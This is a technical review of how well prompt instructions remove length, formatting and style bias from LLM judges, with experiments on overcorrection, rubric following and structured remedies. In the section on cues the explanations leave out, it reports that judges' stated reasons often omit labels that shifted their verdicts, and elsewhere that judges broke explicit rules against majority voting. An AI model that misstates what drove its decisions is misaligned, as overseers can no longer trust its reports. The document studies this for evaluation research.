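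Both templates also tell the judge to avoid position bias, but it still favoured the first answer in all four rows. It agreed with people between 11 and 37 percentage points more often when their preferred answer came first. Position bias was smaller on average with the other four templates in each table, though only slightly for GPT-4o.

### Asking for concision

Another of the templates suggests that asking for concision might work better than banning length. It comes from the paper that introduced direct preference optimisation, a method for training models on preferences. For summaries, the judge chooses the one that covers the most important points without "unimportant or irrelevant details", and the prompt describes a good summary as "both precise and concise". For conversations, the only criterion is which response is more helpful.

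With GPT-4o-mini, the length bias was 0.162 for the summaries and 0.463 for the conversations. Part of this gap comes from the task, since Wei and colleagues found more length bias on conversations in general. But when they used a template from another paper for both tasks with the same judge, the bias rose only from 0.257 to 0.294. If the task alone explained the gap, both templates should have shown a similar increase. The request for concision may account for much of the rest. This compares only two templates on one model, and both may differ between the tasks in other ways, so the effect of the request still needs to be tested directly.

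Asking a judge for concision also differs from telling it to ignore length, because it gives the judge a reason to prefer the shorter answer. That suits summaries but could do harm where people want detail. The risk is probably greater with newer judges. The models that Wei and colleagues tested all favoured longer answers, but when Lukassen and colleagues gave the MT-Bench sentences to judges from 2026, those judges marked padded answers down.

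## Overcorrection towards short and plain answers

A judge told to ignore length still reads answers of different lengths, so it can only adjust its verdict for the presumed effect of length. If it adjusts too much, it starts to favour short answers, including ones that leave out something important. It can also overcorrect for formatting and favour plain text. The risk depends a lot on the judge, since some start out neutral or already prefer brevity.

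### A counterweight of fixed size

A simple model shows the problem. When a judge compares a longer answer with a shorter one, let its leaning be

$$v = q + a\ell - c$$

Here $q$ is how much better the longer answer's content is, $\ell$ is how much longer that answer is, $a$ is the weight the judge gives to length, and $c$ is the counterweight the instruction adds. The judge leans towards the longer answer when $v$ is positive and towards the shorter one when it is negative. Because verdicts are partly random, we model the probability of choosing the longer answer as $1/(1+e^{-v})$.

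In the padded pairs that Soumik built, the extra text adds nothing, so $q$ is about zero. If $\ell = 1$ for these pairs, a judge's signed bias score $B$ without any instruction gives its weight on length:

$$a = \ln\frac{1+B}{1-B}$$

The last column shows what the model predicts if someone tunes an instruction until Llama 3.3-70B is a neutral judge, which takes $c = 0.94$, and then uses the same instruction with other judges.

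| Judge | Measured score, no instruction | $a$ | Predicted score with $c = 0.94$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.85 | -0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.49 | -0.22 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | -0.08 | -0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | -0.24 | -0.53 |

GPT-4o starts out almost neutral and ends up choosing the shorter answer in about 74% of pairs. Its new bias is slightly larger than the one the instruction removed from Llama. (The numbers are only illustrative. They ignore ties, and the measured scores include the 16 pairs in which the expansion had failed.)

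An instruction that made a judge ignore length would set $a$ to zero instead of subtracting $c$, and all five judges would end at zero. Real instructions may do some of both. An easy test would be to give the same instruction to several judges with different starting scores. If the scores all end near zero, the instruction removes the preference, whereas if they all move by about the same amount, it subtracts a fixed amount from the preference. Nobody seems to have published this test.

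The maths experiments give some idea of how strong the push towards short answers is, because the correct answer was always the shorter one and any such push would raise the log-odds of a correct verdict. Yin and colleagues tested three judges with and without a warning about length, and the warning changed the log-odds by between -0.12 and +0.24, far less than the 0.94 that Llama would need. So there is no sign of a large push on questions with a right answer. It could be stronger on open-ended answers, where the judge has less to base its verdict on.

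The model also makes accuracy on truncation controls harder to interpret. With $c = 0.94$, GPT-4o's accuracy on them would fall from 96% to 90%, and Llama's from 88% to 74%. GPT-4o's loss is overcorrection, because it had no preference for length to remove. Llama loses more even though the instruction has made it exactly neutral, because its bonus for length had been helping it choose the complete answer. A fall in accuracy on the controls is therefore a real loss, but it doesn't prove that the judge has overcorrected.

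### Why one size doesn't fit

The right correction varies even for a single judge. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for longer answers changed with the length difference in a different way for each of their three creative-writing prompts. They concluded that adjusting verdicts afterwards is hard without knowing the pattern for each prompt. The preference also doesn't always grow with the length difference. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, LLM judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the gap was 40 to 100 words, but less often when it was larger.

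Parts of the prompt that aren't instructions about length can also shift a judge's preference for longer or shorter answers. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score on the padded pairs went from -0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from -0.12 to +0.06. Combining the reasoning with a rubric and a position swap gave +0.28 and +0.14. With 50 pairs the individual changes are uncertain, but four of the five judges moved towards longer answers under both prompts. Someone who tunes a length instruction on a short prompt and later adds a rubric would have to retune the instruction.

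Formatting has the same problem, perhaps worse. Soumik recommends either normalising the formatting before judging or telling judges to disregard it. GPT-4o's preference for markdown was +0.40 on factual questions and -0.45 on creative writing. In the model, an instruction just strong enough to make GPT-4o neutral on factual questions would push its creative-writing score to -0.72. Each measured score comes from only 20 verdicts, but the bias seems to change sign with the topic. Normalising the formatting can correct for that, but an instruction that pushes against markdown by a fixed amount can't.

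### How the wording tilts the result

People who want a judge to be fair about length write quite different sentences.

| Wording | What it asks for | Likely effect on a judge that already prefers brevity |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not favour longer answers" | Removing a bonus for length | None if the judge follows it exactly, otherwise a larger penalty on length |
| "Do not penalise short answers" | Removing a penalty on brevity | The same |
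| "Prefer concise answers" | Rewarding brevity | A larger penalty on length, by design |
| "Length should count neither for nor against an answer" | Removing a preference in either direction | A move back towards neutral |

When a judge compares two answers, the first two wordings are equivalent, because favouring the longer answer and penalising the shorter one have the same effect on the verdict. A prompt with both therefore pushes the judge twice in the same direction, though it may look balanced. Yin and colleagues' bias-aware prompt for verbosity includes both wordings but has no matching protection for long answers. They balance their prompt for authority bias better by telling the judge to ignore the "presence or absence of references".

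Current advice can be one-sided as well. For position bias, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a neutral instruction that the order of the responses should not influence the evaluation. For verbosity bias, it suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length. The word "unnecessary" offers some protection against overcorrection, but only if the judge checks whether the extra text is needed. The guide's alternative is to cut all responses to a fixed length before judging. This is riskier because the judge never sees the removed text, so a complete answer becomes something like the shortened one in a truncation control.

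Telling a judge to "prefer concise answers" is sometimes right. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts for *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* that need only a very short answer. Some ask for a fact such as the capital of Australia or for a one-line shell command, and one type is a message that just reads "help", where the best reply is a brief question. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt and measured how many characters a model adds beyond it. Extra text is a defect on these prompts, and a judge that strictly ignored length couldn't mark it down. The same preference for brevity would do harm when a user asks for a thorough explanation.

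An instruction that favours neither long nor short answers is the safest choice when the questions are mixed, but it may not work. The 2026 judges penalised padding even when told "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." A rule that ties length to the request is probably better, like the LLMBar rule against outputs that contain more or less than the instruction asks for, though the effect of that rule alone is unknown.

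### Measured cases

There is little direct evidence of overcorrection. No published experiment seems to compare these wordings on the same items, or to test whether adding an instruction against verbosity makes complete answers lose to truncated ones. The closest studies used the instruction in every trial and measured the direction of the judge's bias.

De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B compare AI-written job interviews and decide which was less likely to be AI-generated. The judges compared every pair within 100 sets of four interviews, in both orders, giving 1,200 verdicts per judge. The prompt included the sentence "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". With this instruction, longer interviews did slightly worse with both judges, and the effect was statistically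 significant but very small. Longer individual turns still helped an interview win, and this effect was stronger.

De Baer and colleagues conclude that the instruction effectively counters the usual preference for length. The result fits that conclusion, with a slight overshoot towards shorter interviews. But they did not run the judges without the instruction, so the result would also fit an instruction that had no effect. They also generated the interviews with two methods, which differed in length, and one won far more often than the other. The regression on length may therefore partly reflect which method produced the interview. The instruction mentions conversation length, and the judges may have applied it only to that, which could explain the contrast between whole interviews and single turns.

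Lukassen and colleagues found the larger effect in the 2026 judges, which changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 when the better answer was padded. One of their items is a question about the price of a pen. The better answer works it out in three plain sentences, and the worse one reaches the same result in slang ("boom, you got the mag price"). The padded version of the better answer repeats itself and ends by firmly concluding that the pen costs exactly $1. A judge that changes its verdict on an item like this is choosing slang over repetition, which isn't clearly wrong.

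It is also unclear how much the instruction contributed. The judges may have disliked padding anyway. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which supplied the test items, had already found that some models were averse to very wordy answers while others preferred length. Its benchmark pads only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding keeps its correct verdict and the aversion doesn't show. Lukassen and colleagues detected the aversion because they padded the better answer too.

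The clearest measured case of overcorrection is the score subtraction that Zhou and colleagues tried, which lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs while raising it on adversarial ones. But they adjusted the scores arithmetically rather than adding an instruction to the prompt.

### One sentence that made a judge stricter

A single added sentence can shift a judge's overall leaning, although the sentence in this example wasn't about length. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates people using a website and then recommends improvements. GPT-5.4 judged whether each recommendation was useful. On 43 recommendations that three human experts had also rated, the judge was too generous, with a false positive rate of 0.43. When Chowdhury and colleagues added a sentence telling it to "BE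 VERY HARSH" and to answer no unless it thought three annotators would all agree, its agreement with the human majority (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

With 43 items, the improvement is probably a net gain of only one to three verdicts, which could easily be chance. The remedy also seems to have been tested on the same items in which the bias was found. Switching the judge to GPT-5.5 raised kappa further, to 0.59.

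The sentence may have made GPT-5.4 too strict. It rated 78% of the high-priority recommendations useful, 40% of the medium-priority ones and 3% of the low-priority ones. The shares that all three experts rated useful were 89%, 59% and 38%. The judge thus seems to have accepted a smaller share of recommendations than the experts did unanimously, especially of the low-priority ones. The comparison is rough because the judge's figures appear to cover the full set of 1,200 recommendations and the human figures only the 43.

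Judges given the harsh sentence also disagreed about how many recommendations were useful. GPT-5.4 rated 45% of the system's recommendations in the main comparison as useful, while GPT-5.5 rated 64% as useful. Both judges still ranked the three systems under test in the same order.

### Moving a threshold is not ignoring a feature

We can think of a judge that accepts or rejects single items as giving each a score and accepting those above a threshold. Telling the judge to "be very harsh" raises the threshold, so it rejects more items, both good and bad, but this doesn't change which items score higher than others.

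To ignore a feature such as length, a judge has to change its scores, because moving the threshold for accepting answers isn't enough. Suppose a padded answer deserves 6 points but gets 2 more for its length, while a short answer deserves 7 and gets no bonus. The judge scores them 8 and 7, so no threshold accepts only the better answer. A threshold of 6.5 accepts both, 7.5 accepts only the padded answer, and 8.5 rejects both. Without the length bonus, the scores are 6 and 7, and a threshold of 6.5 accepts only the short answer.

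In a pairwise comparison, general harshness has no effect if it lowers both scores equally. The counterweight $c$ applies only to the longer answer and sets a threshold that answer must clear to win. If $c$ is raised, the judge rejects more padding, but also more answers whose extra length is useful. To make the judge reject more padding and fewer useful long answers, an instruction would have to reduce $a$ or help the judge estimate $q$ better.

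So the gain in the UX study is good evidence that wording can change how readily a judge accepts things, but poor evidence that it can make a judge disregard something.

### The case that overcorrection is a minor problem

Yin and colleagues write that the gap between their methods on authority bias "is not over-correction", but they are referring to the second-pass review, not the warning in the prompt. The warning also did little visible damage, but any damage would have been hard to see because the invented citations were always in the wrong answer.

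Lukassen and colleagues show how misleading this arrangement can be. Their typed decision models tend to mark down answers with an invented citation, without any instruction about citations. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was in the better one. Someone who tested only the first case would have concluded that citations made the models better judges.

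People like longer answers too, so a judge with no preference for length may agree with them less. In *PARIKSHA*, people leaned towards the longer answer slightly more than the LLM judges did. An instruction that made those judges ignore length would presumably have reduced their agreement with people.

The best numbers on overcorrection come from a statistical correction for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and Liang, 2024) estimates what a judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. Hu and colleagues compared the corrected results with human verdicts for three kinds of GPT-4 answers: concise ones, detailed ones, and ones written with a prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind won against the benchmark's reference answers, except in the last column, where people compared the answers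 with references of similar length.

| Kind of answer | People | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, corrected for length | People, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Against the first column, the correction overshoots badly. The uncorrected judge was within about 5 points of people every time, and the correction moved it 7 to 24 points away. Hu and colleagues take this as a flaw in the method. However, the correction is supposed to predict preferences between answers of equal length, so the last column is arguably the fairer comparison. There the errors are about 6, 2 and 10 points. They are much smaller, but all three still favour the shorter answers. (The references differ between the two human columns, so the comparison isn't exact.)

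Dubois and colleagues found that the same correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. This result is consistent with the table. Hu and colleagues varied the length of one model's answers, and the longer ones mostly contained more information, so people had good reason to prefer them. A leaderboard compares many models, some of which write long answers without saying more, so a correction can remove more error than it adds.

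## Why stated criteria often fail to decide the verdict

A debiasing instruction usually appears in a prompt with several other criteria, and it can only work if the judge's verdict depends on the instructions in the prompt. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 suggest that the verdict often depends on the prompt less than the prompt's author would expect, for four possible reasons. The criteria may not determine a winner, so the judge has to choose one some other way. The judge may reach much the same verdict with or without the criteria. It may respond to cues that it never mentions in its explanations. Finally, "ignore length" may not specify anything definite for the judge to do.

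### Criteria that leave the winner open

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two travel options and their cost, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria: naming two options, mentioning the cost, selecting one option and using at most 12 words. Each answer meets two of them. The longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the first two criteria carry 70% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if the last two do. The rubric gives no weights, so it supports neither verdict. A judge that picks a winner anyway has added its own value judgment, which Pan and colleagues call silent value completion when the judge doesn't disclose it. The MT-Bench prompt leaves a similar gap, because it tells the judge to reward detail but not to let length influence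 the verdict.

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test what judges do when criteria conflict. The tasks are simple, such as comparing two numbers or converting units, and a program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly compare 66 with 11, and the judge must choose between the complete one and the concise one.

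In the most controlled version of the test, the judge gets a list of which answer is ahead on each criterion, but not the answers themselves. It must apply the rule that an answer wins only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer is ahead on something, the judge must reply that the winner is undetermined. The prompt forbids inventing weights or priorities, or choosing the answer that wins more criteria.

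Six open-weight judges, none using reasoning, correctly judged all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner, at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). Only about a quarter of these picks, 577 in all, went to the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped. All 577 went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria, although the prompt had banned deciding by majority count. Many of the other picks reflected position bias. GLM-4-9B chose the same position in both orders on 766 pairs.

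These judges broke a plain ban, but reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. With reasoning enabled, three judges, two of them from the original six, broke the rule only twice in 9,720 verdicts. So even fairly small models can follow a ban on a shortcut if they can check each step and have room to do so. A ban on considering length is much harder to check because the judge isn't told which advantages come from length.

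Reasoning also can't supply a trade-off that the prompt leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it picked one in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state why one criterion should outweigh another. (The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may explain part of the difference.)

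Whether this is a fault depends on the task. People who ask for a winner usually want one, and the judge may well choose as they would. But they can't tell from the verdict whether the judge gave more weight to completeness or concision.

Bias can also enter when a judge scores each criterion, before it weighs them against each other. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 23 pairs in which, according to all four human raters, each answer was better in some respect. Even with the explicit rule, it picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid verdicts. It was still following the rule, because in those cases its own scores put one answer ahead with no disadvantages. If a judge rates a longer answer as more complete and, because of its length, also as more accurate, its scores show no conflict between the two criteria, so telling it how to weigh them won't change the verdict.

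People also score the same criteria differently. When Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to a rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, compared with 28.8% when they used the other raters' average scores. A judge could therefore follow a rubric perfectly and still often disagree with the person who wrote it.

### Does style outweigh the other criteria?

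Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to measure how much weight judges themselves give to each criterion. They changed the Arena-Hard prompt so that the judge rated each answer on five criteria and then gave an overall preference. The table shows how closely each criterion's score tracked the overall score across the tested models, averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

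| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The prompt listed conciseness alongside the other criteria, but conciseness had almost no relation to the verdict. The correlation for style is harder to interpret, because a judge that likes an answer for its content may also give it a high style score, without style having affected the verdict. The models tested also ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model that presumably does badly on nearly everything, and this wide range raises most of the correlations.

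A second experiment comes closer to showing causation, because Feuer and colleagues altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Falsifying one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone by 96%.

The compressed answers should have gained on conciseness, so the judge either gave that criterion very little weight or rated the answers much worse on other criteria. Some of that loss may be fair, since extreme compression makes an answer hard to read. The 13% is also weak evidence that judges disregard correctness, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and may have missed many of the errors. A newer judge would probably catch more, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

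Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, then asked how well a judge's criterion scores predict its own overall verdict. They fitted the equation

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on item $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the judge's score for criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They also tried a more flexible equation that lets criteria interact. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning and about 90% without.

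The near-perfect correlations of the year before don't contradict this finding, because they were computed from averages for whole models. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of the noise in single verdicts. A judge can therefore rank models in line with its criterion scores even when many of its individual verdicts don't follow from them.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses the measure, treats the unexplained part as implicit bias. That seems too strong, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion matters for each kind of question, while the equation allows only one set of weights for all questions. A judge that put correctness first for maths and style first for poetry would be following the prompt, yet the equation would fit its verdicts badly. Random variation also adds to the unexplained part,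 as do unreadable outputs, which the study counted as ties. The measure shows that a user can't recover these judges' verdicts from their criterion scores, but it doesn't show that an irrelevant feature accounts for the rest.

### Removing or reversing the criteria

Researchers can also test whether criteria matter by removing them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer clinical questions that US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. The same models then judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one. They scored each answer for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight answers to each question. For 100 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers without seeing any criteria.

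The two rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs and on the best answer 87.1% of the time. All eight places matched in only 16.1% of cases, but on average the rankings differed on just two to three of the 28 pairs that eight answers form. The judges' tendency to favour their own answers hardly changed either. With the criteria, they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.26 without the criteria.

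The rubric clearly didn't determine much, but there are several reasons not to conclude that judges ignore rubrics:

- The prompt told judges that the ranking need not follow the criterion scores.
- The answers differed a lot in quality. Claude Opus 5 came first in 69.3% of the rankings, so two otherwise unrelated rankings would share a winner at least 52% of the time.
- Accuracy, usefulness and completeness are what a sensible judge of medical answers would look for anyway. Removing the list may have changed little because the judges already applied it.

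Ansari and colleagues didn't rerun the judges with an unchanged prompt, so some of the 8.5% of pairs that differed may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The rubric's real effect could be even smaller.

A rubric that asks for something unusual is a better test of whether a judge applies the stated criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed a criterion but left the answer unchanged, so that a passing answer should now fail and a failing one should pass. They used criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by one model and 32.2% for answers written by another. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 cases.

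They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. This could happen even if the judge evaluates the answers properly, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, a classifier that has learned that most answers don't give an exact drug dose will often be right when a criterion requires one.

The reversals are more worrying, but they probably overstate the problem. An answer can fail both versions of a criterion. If the original requires recommending a drug and the reversed one requires advising against it, an answer that doesn't mention the drug fails both, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, with only a manual quality check. The judge dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the ones most people would use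 now.

Still, the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested also missed most changes of substance, and people had confirmed the direction of each edit in that experiment. The judges were about 12 percentage points better at noticing when a scientific claim had been extended to more situations than when it had been made more forceful, for example by removing a "may". All seven showed this difference.

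Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed only the numbers. In one version of the rubric 5 meant excellent, and in the other 1 did. The descriptions of good and bad answers stayed the same, so after converting the reversed scores back (6 minus the score), a judge that reads the rubric should give the same result. To allow for instability, they compared this agreement with the agreement between two runs of the normal rubric:

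$$\Delta = A_{\text{rerun}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

$\Delta$ was above 0.02, the margin allowed for noise, in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On a set of graded summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its original score 97.7% of the time with the normal rubric but only 80.8% with the reversed one. The figures were 90.1% and 65.2% for GPT-4o-mini, and 86.2% and 81.9% for GPT-5.4.

This is probably the clearest evidence that habit can interfere with a stated instruction, since "1 means excellent" is unambiguous and doesn't conflict with anything else in the prompt. However, the effect is small for some judges, and the measure counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. The experiment also tests whether judges follow an unfamiliar scale, not whether they apply the criteria behind it.

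Prompts can still change how lenient a judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 answers as accurate or not, and found that detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points. The judges' accuracy rarely changed much, so the detailed prompts seem mostly to have moved the judges' threshold for calling an answer accurate, as the "be very harsh" sentence did in the UX study.

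### Cues that the explanations leave out

If judges explained their verdicts accurately, a user could check a debiasing instruction by reading the explanations to see whether length or tone still came up. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can be used this way. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave each text a made-up label, such as a writing date of 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts. They measured the labels' influence by how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label.

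The table shows some of the results for six judges from 2024 and 2025. A positive shift means the judge preferred the newer or more educated author or, for ethnicity, the author labelled Black.

| Label | Judge | Texts | Explanations that mention the label | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | GPT-4o | Factual answers | 0% | 30 |
| Date | Gemma-3-27B | Factual answers | 46% | 37 |
| Date | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 57% | 32 |
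| Date | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 0% | 71 |
| Education | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 13% | 74 |
| Ethnicity | Gemma-3-27B | Factual answers | 25% | 0 |
| Ethnicity | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 46% | -3 |

Most judges never mentioned the dates, although the dates clearly affected their verdicts. Gemma and Qwen mentioned them about half the time on factual questions, and their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Judges often mentioned the ethnicity labels, but those had almost no effect on verdicts. Whether a judge mentions a cue therefore reveals little about whether the cue influenced it.

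A judge can evidently notice a cue and still be influenced by it. A vague debiasing instruction, such as a warning that expressions of certainty "may be deceiving", may therefore do little more than draw attention to them.

The study can't show whether telling judges to ignore the labels would work, because the prompt never told them to. Preferring the newer answer also has some justification on factual questions, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but hardly any for stories. The output format put the verdict before the reason, so the explanation couldn't affect the choice. A judge that had to discuss the label first might behave differently.

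A user can test whether a length instruction works by swapping, padding or trimming the answers and looking at the verdicts. This is much better than assuming it works because the judge's explanations no longer mention length.

### Why "ignore length" is unclear

The other explanations concern how judges handle a criterion, but with length there is also a problem in the criterion itself. Hu and colleagues write the quality that a judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ as

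$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

where $D$ is desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and $H$ is information mass. They estimate $H$ with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds once the question is known. Length isn't in the equation. It affects the verdict because longer answers usually have a larger $H$.

To test this, they had GPT-4 write different versions of its answers to the questions in AlpacaEval and judge each version against the originals. An ordinary answer should win half the time. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also did much worse than the originals. But answers won more often when the prompt only asked for more detail, and less often when it asked for concise answers.

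Their prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers also raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, from 15.5% to 29.9%. The model itself was the same, but its answers had more of the qualities the judge favors, some of which were presumably useful to readers too.

This account fits the newer judges well. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down padded answers, but the eight judges in the medical study favoured longer ones. Ansari and colleagues estimate that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the position and the model that wrote the answer. A judge that penalises repetition and rewards information would show both patterns. But the medical result is only a correlation, and the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete, so nobody knows how much of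 the preference was deserved.

The trouble with the instruction becomes clear when we ask what verdict it requires. Suppose one answer explains four causes of a war in 400 words, and the other explains two of them in 200 words, equally well. To ignore length, the judge could imagine both answers at the same length, but there are several ways to do that:

- Cut the long answer to its first two causes. The answers are now equal.
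- Extend the short answer with the two missing causes. They are equal again, but the judge has given the short answer credit for something it doesn't contain.
- Compress the long answer to 200 words and keep all four causes. The long answer wins.
- Compare the information per word. They are equal, and a third answer that gives one cause in a single short sentence may beat both.

These are all reasonable readings of "ignore length", but they lead to different verdicts unless the extra text is pure padding. "Give no credit for repetition or irrelevant material" is therefore a clearer instruction.

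Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the judge a reference answer about as long as the one being tested, so the judge doesn't have to assess how good an answer would be at a different length. This makes the comparison well defined, but the judge is now deciding which answer is better for its length rather than which is better.

The split also assumes that quality is the sum of two parts, but the experiments show only that both parts matter. Entropy doesn't distinguish useful information from irrelevant facts, so a judge has to decide what is relevant before it can decide what counts as information. Requests for detail may also have made GPT-4's answers more accurate or better organised, so not all of the gain may have come from $H$.

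Confident wording, like length, can be hard to separate from substance. In a scientific paper, "may improve" and "substantially improves" make different claims, so Chen and colleagues did not include changes to hedging among the edits that shouldn't affect a verdict.

### Is the bias too deep for a prompt?

Researchers disagree about what these failures show about the models. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav and colleagues argue that models associate style with quality in a way that instructions can't override. They suggest that this association comes from training data, where informal language appears mostly in forum posts and social media and formal language in books and papers, so models learn to associate slang with poor content.

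Yin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, suggesting that strong models have already learned about biases such as deference to authority but don't apply what they've learned by default when they judge. A warning works because it prompts them to apply it. Yin and colleagues also distinguish bias from faulty reasoning. Other researchers have found that models are poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, but a biased judge may already have all the information it needs to reach the right verdict.

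The essay grades fit the first view, since both graders kept deducting points for slang despite two explicit instructions not to. The reversed scales fit it too, since the familiar meaning of the numbers partly overrode a clear new one. The training-data explanation has little direct support, though. Qwen, which had more multilingual training data, deducted less than Llama for non-native phrasing, as one would expect if familiarity mattered. But it also deducted less for informal language and grammar mistakes, so it may just be a more lenient grader.

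The citation experiments fit the second view. A warning corrected more than half of Claude's errors, which would be hard to explain if no prompt could affect the bias. Warnings also helped with two other biases that Yin and colleagues tested. One about majority opinion raised Gemma's accuracy from .902 to .958, and one about positive framing raised Claude's from .864 to .908, although gpt-oss-120b hardly changed in either case. Pan and colleagues' TradeoffBench results also support this view. The same models broke the ban on majority voting with reasoning off and almost never with it on, so their weights can't have made the failure unavoidable. However, that test used bare lists of criteria, with no slang or polished prose that could trigger a learned association.

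Warnings about length failed, but this doesn't clearly support either side because many of the errors probably came from unsolved maths problems. The results with swapped date labels are also inconclusive because no prompt asked the judges to ignore the labels.

The two views can both be true. A model can strongly associate slang with poor quality and still set that association aside when it has facts to judge by. With an essay, its judgment of the argument may not be separate from its judgment of the style.

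An experiment could test these views by having the same graders score the same essays with no ban, with the two short bans, and with a longer prompt that tells them to restate each argument in plain English before scoring it. If Jadhav and colleagues are right, informal essays should lose about the same number of points under every prompt. If the graders can judge the argument but don't do so by default, restating it should remove most of the deduction.

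## The instruction compared with a second pass, structured prompts and statistical correction

A debiasing instruction relies on the judge to correct its own preference while it decides. Some other remedies add steps, such as having the judge review its verdict or score each criterion separately. Others leave the verdicts unchanged and correct the results afterwards. Some of these remedies have reduced length and formatting bias more than the instruction did, but they need more calls to the model, human labels or a large set of verdicts. Few studies have compared any of them with an instruction on the same items.

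### Reviewing the verdict

Yin and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of this kind. Their second-pass review takes three calls to the model instead of one:

1. The judge picks an answer with the standard prompt.
2. The same model receives the question, both answers, the verdict and a definition of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether that bias influenced the verdict and ends with yes or no.
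3. The judge reads the question and answers again, along with its verdict and the analysis, and makes a final choice. It may overrule the analysis.

They also tried an outside critic in the middle step, RBD-8B, the bias detector that Yang and colleagues had trained on four biases, including verbosity and position but not formatting. The table shows accuracy on the 500 items for each bias.

| Bias | Judge | Standard prompt | Bias-aware prompt | Review by the judge | Review by RBD-8B |
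|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Claude Opus 4.6 | .940 | .952 | .986 | .978 |
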